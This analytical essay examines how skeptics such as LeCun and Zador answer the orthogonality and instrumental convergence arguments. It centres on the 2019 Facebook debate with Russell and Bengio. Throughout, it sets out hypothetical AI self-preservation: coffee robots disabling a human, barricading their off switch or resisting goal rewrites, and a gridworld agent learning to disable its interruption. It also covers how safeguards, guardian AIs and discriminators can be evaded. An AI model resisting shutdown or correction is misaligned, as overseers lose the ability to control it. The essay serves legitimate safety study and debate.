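# How prominent AI risk skeptics answer the orthogonality and instrumental convergence arguments

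## What the two theses claim and what counts as answering them

Much of the case that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity rests on the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that the same means are useful for a wide range of final goals. These means include staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping one's goals unchanged. Together, the theses give a reason to worry about a machine that nobody designed to be hostile, because its intelligence would not guarantee good goals, and even a harmless-looking goal could give it a reason to resist the people in charge of it.

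Prominent critics of the case include the computer scientists Yann LeCun, Melanie Mitchell, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the philosopher Maarten Boudry, and several academic philosophers who have examined the arguments in technical detail. Some critics reject one of the two theses, while others dispute neither and reject the conclusion on different grounds. Both theses have stronger and weaker versions, so whether a critic has answered them depends a good deal on the exact wording.

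### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's theses

The convergence thesis came first. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper that appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm unless their designers take care. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture from March 2008, made the point with a chess-playing robot. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal and however engineers built the system. If someone unplugs the robot, it plays no more chess. That outcome scores very low by the robot's own measure, so actions that prevent it score high. Actions that gain resources also score high, because more computing power means better chess. The same reasoning applies to the robot's goals. Omohundro (2013),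 in *Rational agents have universal drives*, pointed out that a robot that also came to care about checkers would play less chess, so a robot that cares only about chess has a reason to resist the change.

The argument assumes that the robot is consistent. Omohundro expected this because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will burn fuel driving in circles. A system able to inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove such flaws. In the limit, it would act like the rational agent of economics, which assigns every outcome a number (its utility) and picks the action with the highest expected utility. He also allowed exceptions. A machine whose goal is to turn itself off has no reason to stay on, and a machine in a conflict might deliberately acquire a taste for retribution because this would deter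 a rival who knew of it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave both theses their standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He used "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He argued that such skill can serve any end, including counting grains of sand, making paperclips or calculating the digits of pi forever. He set aside a few odd cases, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so may not stay intelligent for long.

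Bostrom drew some support for the orthogonality thesis from David Hume's view that beliefs, even true moral ones, never move anyone to act without a desire. But he did not rest the thesis on this view. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, a very intelligent agent might never acquire those beliefs, or might have other desires strong enough to override them. Bostrom also distinguished intelligence from rationality in the richer sense that some philosophers use. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. That man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and planning ability is what matters for predicting what a powerful system will do.

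Bostrom defines instrumental convergence as the claim that attaining certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He lists five, each with qualifications: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. For example, an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. An agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it lacks technology that makes resources easy to gather, or if its rivals are equally powerful.

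### Three readings of orthogonality

Readers have taken the orthogonality thesis in at least three ways, and each way calls for a different rebuttal.

On the weakest reading, the orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. Bostrom's phrase "in principle" and his footnote about "logically possible" combinations of intelligence and goals both suggest this reading. Stuart Armstrong defended a version of it in *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. To refute it, a critic would need something like a law of nature that rules such minds out.

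A stronger reading is that getting smarter does not, by itself, push a system toward good goals. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) used the thesis this way in *AGI Safety Literature Review*. They denied that a highly intelligent machine must come to see paperclip-making as pointless and turn to art or human happiness, and concluded that beneficial goals "will not emerge automatically as the system gets smarter". A critic of this claim has to explain how greater intelligence would improve a system's goals.

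The third reading is the engineering claim that training will not reliably give AI systems the goals their developers intend. Researchers usually call this alignment difficulty, and it goes well beyond Bostrom's thesis. His footnote adds only that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy, which leaves open how difficult it would be. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, accordingly lists orthogonality and alignment difficulty as separate premises.

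People switch between these readings. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that advocates defend the modest claim about possible minds and then talk as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. Some advocates go further and treat intelligence and goals as statistically unrelated. They reason that because only a tiny fraction of possible goals is compatible with human survival, a superintelligence would almost certainly be dangerous. In an informal poll by the essay's author, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. The confusion seems real, although the samples are tiny and the author concedes that some respondents may have understood "no relationship" in a purely logical sense.

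The risk argument needs orthogonality to show that intelligence alone does not push a system toward good goals. The weaker claim that an intelligent system could have bad goals is not enough. If paperclip maximizers were possible but intelligence nearly always brought benevolence, there would be little to fear from intelligent machines. The stronger claim that intelligence and goals are completely statistically independent is unnecessary, and it is implausible because developers do not draw goals at random from the space of all goals. The risk argument also needs the claim that alignment is difficult, which requires separate evidence.

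The essay's list of reasons why smart machines might turn out friendly illustrates the difference. One is that nearly all developers want friendly machines and may find them about as easy to build as any other kind. That would be very good news, but it would not count against orthogonality, because the friendliness would come from the developers' efforts. Another is that a machine might be unable to model social behavior without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. If so, that would count directly against the claim that intelligence does not improve goals.

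### From useful means to catastrophe

Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence contains the word "implying", and the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks what earns it. He breaks the thesis into two claims and adds a third that the risk argument also requires:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.
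- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** those agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. So a thing can be useful for most of a person's goals without that person pursuing it by every available means. It is even harder to infer that someone who pursues a thing will do so to the point of catastrophe. Most people seek some money, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity. Thorstad attributes this last fact partly to poor prospects of success and partly to most people finding world domination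 unappealing.

Omohundro's chess robot does rob banks. It could use the money for chess books and tutors, and its only goal gives it no reason to avoid robbery or even murder. The two examples are compatible because Thorstad's agent, unlike the robot, has many goals that limit one another.

A made-up example shows how a second goal can change whether the robot resists being unplugged. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on and none if its owner unplugs it, and that resistance works half the time. Resisting is then worth 500 games on average and complying is worth none, so a robot whose only goal is to win games resists. Now add a second goal, deference to the owner, and suppose defying the owner counts as much as giving up 600 wins. Resisting is then worth 500 − 600 = −100, so the robot complies. Staying on would help the robot win at chess in both cases, so Goal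 Realization is true of both robots, but only the robot without the second goal resists.

The second robot would resist if the weight it gives to defiance were cut from 600 games to 400. It would also resist, by a wide margin, if the weight stayed at 600 but 10,000 games were at stake. These two changes correspond roughly to two kinds of serious misalignment that Thorstad describes. In catastrophic underweighting, an agent assigns far too little disvalue to the disempowerment of humans. In rapid swamping, an agent values something else so highly that achievable amounts of it outweigh that disvalue. Thorstad grants that we should expect slightly wrong goals, as in a machine that cares a little too much about whether people drink green tea, but he doubts that the errors would be drastic.

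Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes the same point about survival. Showing that survival helps with one of an agent's final goals does not show that it helps with all the goals the agent weighs together, because these may include respecting the wishes of the people asking the agent to shut down. The inference is even weaker when the agent's survival would cause a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would wreck many of the goals an agent might have.

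Each claim therefore needs a different kind of support. Goal Realization needs little more than means-ends reasoning, and hardly anyone disputes it for survival and resources. Goal Pursuit needs a reason to think that real AI systems choose by weighing outcomes, and that none of their other goals outweighs the instrumentally useful one. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit needs a reason why an agent would not stop at a modest amount of resources. Bostrom argues that an agent that only wants 32 paperclips could keep using extra resources to recheck its count, if it had nothing better to do and could get those resources without giving anything up. With advanced technology and no rivals, he argues, further resources would become steadily easier to acquire. This is a serious argument, but it applies to an agent that is already enormously powerful and has no goal that gives it a reason to avoid harming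 people.

### A survival instinct and a reason to survive

The sentence "an advanced AI would try to survive" can mean two things. One is that intelligence brings with it a built-in drive, like the human fear of death or appetite for dominance. The other is that survival is useful for almost any goal, so a capable planner would have a reason to protect itself even if it placed no value on its own existence. Omohundro and Bostrom defend the second claim. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrates it with a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead.

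Bostrom writes that humans seem to value survival partly for its own sake, but that designers could build an artificial agent that places no such value on it. Under a fairly wide range of conditions, that agent would still care about survival "instrumentally to some degree", provided its goal extends some way into the future. He ranks survival below the preservation of goals for software, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops running, so long as another copy carries on with the same goal.

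Omohundro's vocabulary obscures all this. He called his tendencies "drives", and in 2013 he likened them to human and animal drives. But he defined them more narrowly, as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them, and the same 2013 text describes them as instrumental subgoals. Bostrom objected to the word because it suggests an inner tug that willpower has to resist. He observed that nobody has a "drive" to file a tax return, though filing one is useful to people with very different aims. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) complained that audiences kept dismissing the argument as anthropomorphic or as true only of evolved creatures, a misunderstanding for which he surely bears some of the blame. He replied that the reasoning applies to anything that is trying to accomplish something.

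The two claims need different evidence. The fact that computers did not evolve is a good reason to doubt that they will have a survival instinct, but it has no bearing on whether staying switched on helps a machine finish a task. A critic who disputes the claim about usefulness would have to argue, for instance, that the system does not plan ahead, that its goals expire before anyone would want to shut it down, or that it gives human instructions enough weight to accept shutdown.

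### What an answer has to do

Each skeptic will be judged on whether they state the thesis as its defenders do, say which step of the argument fails, give a reason that bears on that step, and address defenders' existing reply.

A fair statement of the thesis uses the version its best defenders stand by, which is often weaker than the boldest one in print. Omohundro told his Memphis audience that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would develop these tendencies, and wrote in 2013 that the chess robot "will become a killer". Critics who attack those statements are responding to a real position, but they have not answered Bostrom's more guarded claim that many agents with many goals would have some reason to protect themselves and gather resources.

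Thorstad's bank example is a direct answer. He quotes Bostrom's definition and argues that Goal Pursuit does not follow from Goal Realization, because agents have several goals and weigh them against each other. One could object that people have scruples because they are human, and that a badly trained machine might have none. Thorstad responds that language models already show a good grasp of moral constraints, and that known training failures, many of them in very simple systems, fall far short of what a catastrophe would require. Understanding a moral rule may not amount to caring about it, but he does address the objection. He deals separately with the mathematical theorems that are meant to prove power-seeking.

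A skeptic can also defeat the risk argument without disputing either thesis, because the argument has other premises. In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version, which Thorstad sets out, it will become possible and affordable by 2070 to build powerful AI agents that plan and act toward goals, and people will have strong incentives to build them. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive enough to deploy. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over humans, the problem will grow until humanity has lost control altogether, and that loss will be an existential catastrophe. The conclusion depends on every one of these premises, so a skeptic could answer the argument by showing that such agents will not be built or that humans could easily contain them.

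Tarsney defends a version of the claim that power is useful for most final goals, but he is unsure how much weight to give the full argument because he does not know whether alignment will prove hard. Everitt and colleagues report that the engineer Eric Drexler thinks AI research could become superhumanly capable through increasingly automated tools, with no component that plans toward a goal of its own. If he is right and developers keep to that path, both theses could be true of goal-directed agents but matter very little, because nobody would have built such an agent. The usual reply, from Bostrom and the writer Gwern Branwen, is that a tool becomes more useful as its owners hand it more tasks, so competing organizations may be unable to resist turning it into an agent.

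## The 2019 Facebook exchange between LeCun, Zador, Russell and Bengio

The best-known public argument about instrumental convergence took place in the comments under a Facebook post. In September 2019 LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, shared *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, a short opinion piece he and Zador had just published in Scientific American. Russell objected, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had recently shared the Turing Award with LeCun, objected more gently. Ben Pace preserved the thread in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The exchange is a good test of how skeptics answer the instrumental convergence argument because LeCun had to reply directly to Russell, one of its main defenders.

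### No evolution, no survival instinct

Zador and LeCun's article, published on September 26, 2019, begins with two film computers, HAL, which turns on its crew to save itself, and Skynet, which starts a nuclear war. They think such stories rest on the mistaken assumption that intelligence brings an urge to dominate. People assume this, they say, because intelligence helped individuals win social dominance among our primate ancestors. They argue that natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, and that AI systems never needed one because they did not evolve.

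Zador and LeCun cite elephants and orangutans as evidence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone. The females do not seek dominance, and the males occasionally fight over females. Zador and LeCun infer that dominance-seeking is more closely linked to testosterone than to intelligence, and they add that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest. A few species in a short opinion piece cannot establish much about minds in general, but they are enough to show that an intelligent animal need not seek dominance.

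All this affirms the orthogonality thesis. "Intelligence does not provide the goal itself, merely the means to achieve it," Zador and LeCun write, and they conclude that a machine's intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it. Bostrom would agree with both statements. Anyone who accepts them has to rely on the machine's goals to make it safe. The article offers little about how to do that beyond the First Law of Robotics, Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not harm a human being.

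Zador and LeCun never consider that a machine might protect itself because survival helps with some other goal. They argue well against a built-in survival drive, but Omohundro and Bostrom did not rely on one. Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, pointed out in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that the article's subtitle overreaches even about built-in drives, because the fact that evolution produces survival instincts does not mean that nothing else can.

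Ignorance is unlikely to explain the omission, because LeCun had met the argument before. In *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, Muehlhauser (2016) told him that the worry was about instrumental goals that happen to harm people, and that he knew of nobody who feared a malevolent machine. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016), Russell and his three co-authors cited a press article about LeCun for the view that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs self-preservation into it. They answered that view with Omohundro's argument.

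### Russell's coffee robot

A commenter named Elliot Olds raised the first challenge in the thread. He put the convergence argument to LeCun using the example of an AI that resists shutdown because its goal is to make money on the stock market, and added that he had never seen LeCun address this.

Russell then put the point as a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choice with states, actions and rewards. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best solution includes pressing the button, even though the robot feels no hatred and has no survival instinct. Russell concluded that his point could not be addressed because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

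For illustration, suppose that delivering the coffee earns the robot a reward of 1, that the human switches the robot off before delivery with probability 0.01, and that disabling the human reduces the reward by *c* because it takes time and battery power. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the human alone and 1 − *c* if it disables the human, so it disables the human whenever *c* is below 0.01. In Russell's version, pressing the button that disables the human carries no such penalty, so even a one-in-a-million chance of being switched off is enough reason for the robot to press it.

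Now suppose the designer adds a penalty of 0.5 for disabling the human. Pressing the button is then worth at most 0.5 and leaving the human alone is worth 0.99, so the robot does the latter. But suppose the robot can also put a barrier around its own off switch, which lowers its reward by 0.002, and the designer never thought of barriers. The penalty does not apply because nobody has disabled the human, so building the barrier is worth 0.998 and the robot builds it. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 500 would make no difference, since the robot never incurs it.

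The general rule is that the robot interferes when

*p* × *V* > *c* + *k*,

where *p* is the chance of switch-off, *V* is the value of the work still to be done, *c* is the cost of interfering, and *k* is whatever penalty applies to the route the robot takes. The left side is the expected loss from switch-off, and the right side is the price of preventing it.

The mathematics is correct, and it supports a limited conclusion about an agent that has one reward and finds the best way to get it. Russell had gone further in *Vanity Fair* in 2017, saying that any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve itself and that a robot fetching coffee would kill anyone who threatened it on the way. The first claim is close to what Thorstad calls Goal Realization, while the second assumes that nothing else the robot values, and no risk to the robot, outweighs the coffee.

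Researchers at DeepMind had already built a toy world of this kind and trained agents in it. In the off-switch test from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), an agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses a point at every step. The short route takes 8 steps and crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the episode ends at step 100. A 12-step detour passes over a button that prevents the freeze. The short route scores 42 or −100, an average of −29, while the detour always scores 38. Researchers still use the test, for example in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026).

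Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms on it, A2C and Rainbow. A2C learned to press the button, as Russell's argument would predict, while Rainbow ignored the interruptions. When an interruption overrode one of Rainbow's moves, the researchers had it learn from the move that took place instead of the one it had chosen, so it never learned that heading for the goal could fail. Russell's "necessarily" is true of the optimal solution, but whether a trained system arrives at that solution depends on how it learns. Goal Pursuit therefore doesn't follow from Goal Realization by mathematics alone.

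### "Who would build that?"

When Bengio asked for a response, LeCun began by restating the argument accurately, including the possibility that the robot might kill someone who got in its way. He said he understood it perfectly well, but thought it relevant only in "a fantasy world" where people are smart enough to design superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them bad objectives with no safeguards. He therefore accepted the reasoning but denied that anyone would build such a machine. He supported this position with five replies, each of which changes something in the coffee case.

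LeCun wrote that the self-preservation instinct disappears after the coffee is delivered, and you can then turn the robot off. The model gives the same result without an instinct, because *V* has fallen to zero and the robot gains nothing by staying on. But the conflict arises before delivery, and LeCun's reply works best for small jobs. Suppose the robot has a contract for 100 deliveries, and there is a 0.01 chance that the human switches it off for good before the first. The expected loss is now 0.01 × 100 = 1. With a free button, disabling the human is worth 99.5 even after the penalty of 0.5, against 99 for leaving the human alone. The penalty that was ample for one delivery is too small for 100, and the machines that would be most valuable to their owners are ones that can take on long jobs.

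**Designers would put safeguard terms in the objective.** LeCun said one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave them out of an open-ended objective. The penalty of 0.5 is such a term, and it works on the route it covers if it is large enough. Once the human has definitely decided to switch the robot off, *p* is 1, so complying is worth nothing, while pressing a button that carries no other penalty is still worth 0.5 after the penalty is subtracted. A bigger penalty would fix that, but no penalty helps with the barrier nobody foresaw. Leike and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with a robot that has to move a box without breaking a vase, scratching the furniture or bumping into anyone. They call listing every such constraint "both labor-intensive and brittle".

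**Designers could add new terms later.** LeCun compared this with the way education and laws shape human behavior. In the coffee case, the engineers would notice the barrier and add a penalty for barriers. Most engineering works this way, and this is probably the most important of his five replies. But the robot judges the update by its present objective. If there is a 0.01 chance that the engineers will rewrite its goal so that it no longer delivers coffee, it has as much reason to prevent the rewrite as to prevent being switched off.

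One way to protect it is to put it out of the agent's reach, which amounts to making *c* very large. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this for today's AI agents, with shutdown and override mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning. LeCun's reply is much stronger in this form, and it holds as long as the agent cannot find a way around the mechanism.

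**Physics limits even a superintelligent machine.** It needs hardware and power, which people can attack, and LeCun noted that a virus can kill a human despite being far less intelligent. In the model, vulnerability makes resistance worse for the machine or less likely to succeed. This is a good reply for a kitchen robot, but a weaker one for software that can copy itself, since Bostrom had already pointed out that such software has less reason to protect any one copy.

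LeCun argued that a machine designed solely to neutralize a rogue machine would win every time, given similar computing power, because specialized machines always beat general ones. He had made the same proposal in a 2016 Facebook post, quoted by Muehlhauser, where he put it between tags marking it as not really serious. He reasoned there that the rogue would have to spend some of its resources on taking over the world, while its opponent could devote everything to the fight.

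In 2016 specialized systems did beat general ones at chess and Go, but a chess program is given the rules and the full position. A guardian would have to detect that something was wrong, perhaps in a plan that looked like ordinary work. LeCun said later in the thread that he had in mind something like a police force with jurisdiction only over AI systems. That would limit the guardian's intended targets, but its designers could still give it the wrong objective.

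The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes noticed that all five replies resemble existing research programs. Researchers already study AI whose only goal is a limited task, ways to limit a system's effects and have it follow norms, agents that accept correction ("corrigibility"), ways to confine a system physically or digitally ("boxing"), and how AI could help make AI safe. Byrnes thought LeCun's ideas were reasonable on their face, but that each is much harder, or less likely to succeed, than it looks. He also complained that LeCun was discouraging people from doing the work. The gridworld result gives some support to his point about difficulty, since one of two standard algorithms learned to disable its own interruption in a world of a few dozen squares.

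### Zador on retaliation

Zador agreed with most of what LeCun had written but questioned a different step, the assumption that switching off the human is the optimal solution. He argued that a robot that is less than omnipotent runs a considerable risk if it kills people, because other people will retaliate, perhaps with "protector robots" at least as well armed as the coffee robot. An omnipotent robot would have endless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. He concluded that the scenarios in which killing all humans is optimal are probably "close to a set of measure 0", or a negligible share of the possibilities.

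His claim holds for ordinary robots under these numbers. If an attack provokes retaliation that prevents the delivery with probability *r*, the attack is worth 1 − *r* − *c*. This exceeds 0.99 only if *r* + *c* is less than 0.01, so a 5% chance of retaliation is more than enough to deter the robot.

This works because the robot risks so little by complying. If the human is certain to switch it off, complying is worth nothing, while an attack with a 5% chance of success is still worth 0.05 minus whatever the robot loses by attacking. Deterrence is therefore weakest when people have decided to shut the robot down, which is also when they most need it to comply. Retaliation could then deter the robot only by taking away something it values beyond this one delivery.

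Zador offered the forcefield, the unforeseen barrier from the worked example, as a reason to worry less, but it is a bigger problem for his argument. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. He also complained that Zador had changed the problem. Russell said that disabling the human is the optimal solution in the MDP as he had defined it, just as 2 + 2 is 4 even though it would not be if one of the 2s were a 3.

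Zador answered that someone who has to find *X* and *Y* that add up to 4 could choose 642 and −638, but that this is hardly a natural choice. He thought the killer coffee robot was a solution of this kind, and that people focus on it because killing is one of their own standard solutions. This is a fair criticism of the way Russell dramatized his case, and good evidence against Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, at least for machines that humans can still punish. It does little to rebut the claim that a machine would resist shutdown. Many different plans would get the coffee delivered, and the barrier, the forcefield and the button are useful because each keeps the human from using the switch.

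### Cars without brakes

LeCun replied to Russell that simple terms in the objective would easily prevent the behavior he feared, and that the other measures were there in case those terms failed. He compared Russell's worry to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which he accepted as true, but he saw no reason why anyone would leave out the brakes. He had made the same comparison in his 2016 post, with a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody could turn off.

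The analogy with car brakes is persuasive because carmakers do fit them despite competition. It breaks down because a car does not plan its route to keep the driver from braking. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) supports LeCun's point about hardware, stating that "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge", but places the difficulty in training an agent that does not learn to avoid the switch.

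Two other researchers, Francesca Rossi and Richard Mallah, joined the exchange. Rossi agreed with LeCun that it would be odd to build a robot that can kill people without giving it priorities that stop it from doing so. But she called value alignment, the task of giving machines human values, "still a research challenge". Mallah answered that there are too many caveats to write them all into an objective, and that people have strong economic reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

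Russell replied to Rossi that people build misaligned machines all the time. The textbook approach, which he calls the standard model, gives a machine a fixed objective and assumes that objective is correct. His examples were social media systems that maximize clicks and photo-labeling systems that minimize total error, regardless of how offensive a particular error is. He wanted to replace the standard model with machines that are uncertain about their objective, so that they learn something about what people want when a human reaches for the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had found that, under certain conditions, such a robot has a reason not to disable its off switch, though it becomes somewhat less useful.

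*Fetch The Coffee!*, an essay from October 2019, defends LeCun's position better than he did. It distinguishes two kinds of robot. The first is a motorized tray programmed to carry coffee, which could scald someone but has no means of plotting against anyone. The second can understand spoken requests it has never heard before. To fetch coffee, it must work out whose coffee is meant and how much to bring, and it must understand that it shouldn't freeze the drink to avoid spills or download a picture of a cup instead. If its general understanding gets all of that right, why expect it to get wrong whether it may kill someone on the way? A machine able to understand the request might already have some safeguards without anyone adding them separately.

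Language models have made this argument more interesting than it was in 2019, because they handle everyday requests in roughly this way. Replies to the essay pointed out that a machine can know exactly what people mean by a request and still pursue something slightly different, such as a high score on a slightly flawed measure of satisfied requests. It would then bring the coffee properly but still have a reason to manipulate people into making easier requests. How often training leaves such a mismatch is an empirical question. The essay at least shows that the dangerous robot is harder to build than Russell's toy model suggests.

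"Nobody would build that" is a fairly good answer to the risk argument. LeCun states the convergence argument as Russell does, says which premise he rejects and gives his reasons. He rejects the premise that alignment is difficult, so he doesn't challenge instrumental convergence itself. His answer is weakest against the existing reply that a capable system would have a reason to interfere with the safeguards and with any attempt to revise them. Bengio raised a version of this reply later in the thread, and LeCun responded by proposing another AI.

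### The orangutan argument

LeCun ended his comment about brakes with a different argument, that instrumental subgoals drive behavior much more weakly than hardwired objectives. He asked how else one could explain why non-social animals such as orangutans do not try to dominate.

This is an objection to instrumental convergence itself. If agents are only weakly motivated to pursue useful means, Goal Realization could be true even though Goal Pursuit is false. The objection has some merit, because a hardwired survival instinct operates whether or not survival serves any further purpose, while the coffee robot has a reason to survive only when surviving helps it fetch coffee. In the first version of the example, staying on is worth only an extra 0.01 to the robot, so even the slightest inconvenience outweighs it.

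But "much weaker" is wrong as a general claim, because under the same rule an instrumental goal is as strong as the difference it makes to the final goal. If the robot has 100 deliveries left and the human is about to switch it off for good, staying on is worth all 100 deliveries, which is its entire final goal.

Orangutans are poor evidence either way. Their behavior could show that instrumental goals are weak only if dominating others were useful to an orangutan and the orangutan could work that out and act on it. An animal that lives alone and feeds itself may gain very little from dominating its neighbors. The example does show that a fairly intelligent creature can have goals without seeking power, which counts against the view that all intelligent agents seek power, but not against Bostrom's more guarded claim. LeCun challenged the right step in the argument, but his reason hardly bears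 on it, and he did not return to the subject in the thread.

### Bengio's summary and Facebook's clicks

Bengio then tried to sum up the disagreement. LeCun and Zador thought it would be stupid to put dominance instincts into machines. Russell replied that imperfect objectives could lead to dangerous behavior without any such instinct. LeCun and Zador thought people would program in protective rules. Russell doubted that the rules could ever be complete, since a powerful system might exploit any remaining gap, as powerful corporations often act legally but immorally. Bengio thought the main question was whether people can handle misaligned values. He was not sure that they can, though he found it reasonable to hope so. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and that Russell might not be, given the stakes. He also worried that someone would release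 a dangerous system out of greed or stupidity, even if everyone else behaved well.

Zador, LeCun's co-author on the article, agreed with much of this. He wrote that value alignment is important and "not a solved problem", a point that LeCun's argument about safeguards plays down. He still thought that talk of killer robots distracted from more serious issues.

LeCun replied that misaligned values are an ancient problem. Parents teach children how to behave, and laws give adults a reason not to steal. Laws also restrain corporations and governments, which he counted as superhuman entities. He admitted that this sometimes fails and called such failures a more immediate existential threat than AI. He argued that machines should be easier to control than any of these because engineers can change their objectives directly. Bengio thought this was a good point. This is LeCun's strongest argument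 about control, but it depends on engineers keeping their access to the machine.

To show how quickly objectives can change, LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell replied that Facebook stopped maximizing clicks because they were the wrong objective. LeCun had said that only extremely stupid people would put a wrong objective into a very powerful machine, but Russell argued that capable people had put one into a system that reached billions of users for hours every day.

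Russell clearly won this point. LeCun wrote in the same discussion that designing good objectives is hard, which is difficult to reconcile with his earlier confidence in "simple terms". But the episode supports LeCun's reply about updates, because Facebook noticed the bad effects and changed the objective. LeCun called the story unremarkable for that reason. Russell acknowledged that the company had fortunately been able to reset the system, but he assumed that the system was still optimizing some fixed objective, inside a profit-maximizing corporation that nobody can switch off.

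LeCun and Russell also argued about whether an existential threat could arise by accident. LeCun thought such threats "have to be explicitly designed". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. Nobody set up fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity, but they pursued profit, foresaw global warming decades ago and campaigned successfully against measures to stop it. The comparison is loose, since companies consist of people who can be persuaded, shamed or voted out. Still, it supports Russell's argument better than the Facebook story does, because the companies resisted correction.

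Bengio asked what would happen if AI systems became able to foil people's attempts to set their objectives. LeCun answered that people could build equally powerful systems to set the objectives. He compared these to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one neural network, the generator, produces outputs such as images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio, who had helped to invent the technique, objected that if the discriminator stays fixed while the generator trains against it, the generator ends up producing a single output that the discriminator accepts. A trained discriminator misjudges some inputs, and a system that optimizes against it will tend to find them, much as the coffee robot found the route without a penalty.

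### The sex of angels

LeCun also objected that the debate was premature, which would make most of the other objections unnecessary. Until somebody has at least the beginning of a design for autonomous AI with non-trivial intelligence, he wrote, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". Near the end of the thread, he told Russell that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Developers trained each system in advance to optimize an objective, he explained, and it then carried out its task without regard to that objective, so it had no way to depart from its original behavior. He said that machines that devised new strategies in pursuit of an objective existed in games and simple simulations, but their learning methods were far too inefficient for the real world.

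This was a fair description of AI in 2019. The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019), a news report on the exchange, quoted a similar view from Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis. They wrote that robots still struggled with doorknobs, and that worrying about superintelligent ones was like worrying in the fourteenth century about traffic accidents.

The objection is that there will be no agents for the two theses to apply to, not that either thesis is false. This is a legitimate way to resist the risk argument, but it fails if such agents are built. Russell replied that nobody needs to know how a future system will achieve its objective to see that greater success at a badly chosen objective would be a problem. By 2026, much of the objection no longer held. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes AI agents that carry out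 multi-step plans with real consequences, and warns that a sufficiently capable one may resist or get around shutdown to preserve its goals.

LeCun's remark about training in advance has held up better. A system trained to score well on an objective does not necessarily pursue that objective once deployed. Rainbow's indifference to interruptions is a small example. Anyone who applies Russell's MDP to a real system has to show that the system behaves as though it were maximizing something.

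The objection is also hard to reconcile with LeCun's confidence about safeguards. If nobody has a design for the machine, nobody can know that its safeguards will be simple. The lack of a design is also a reason to doubt Russell's certainty in *Vanity Fair* that the machine would kill to get coffee.

### Catching mistakes in time

LeCun's last comment in the thread listed points he thought everyone might agree on. People cannot predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objective functions must be open to change, and people must update them whenever bad effects appear. There should also be an easy way to train minor parts of an objective through simple interaction, somewhat as parents raise children. He thought the remaining disagreement might be about the risk of accidentally producing a system powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence, with a bad objective that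 nobody could modify.

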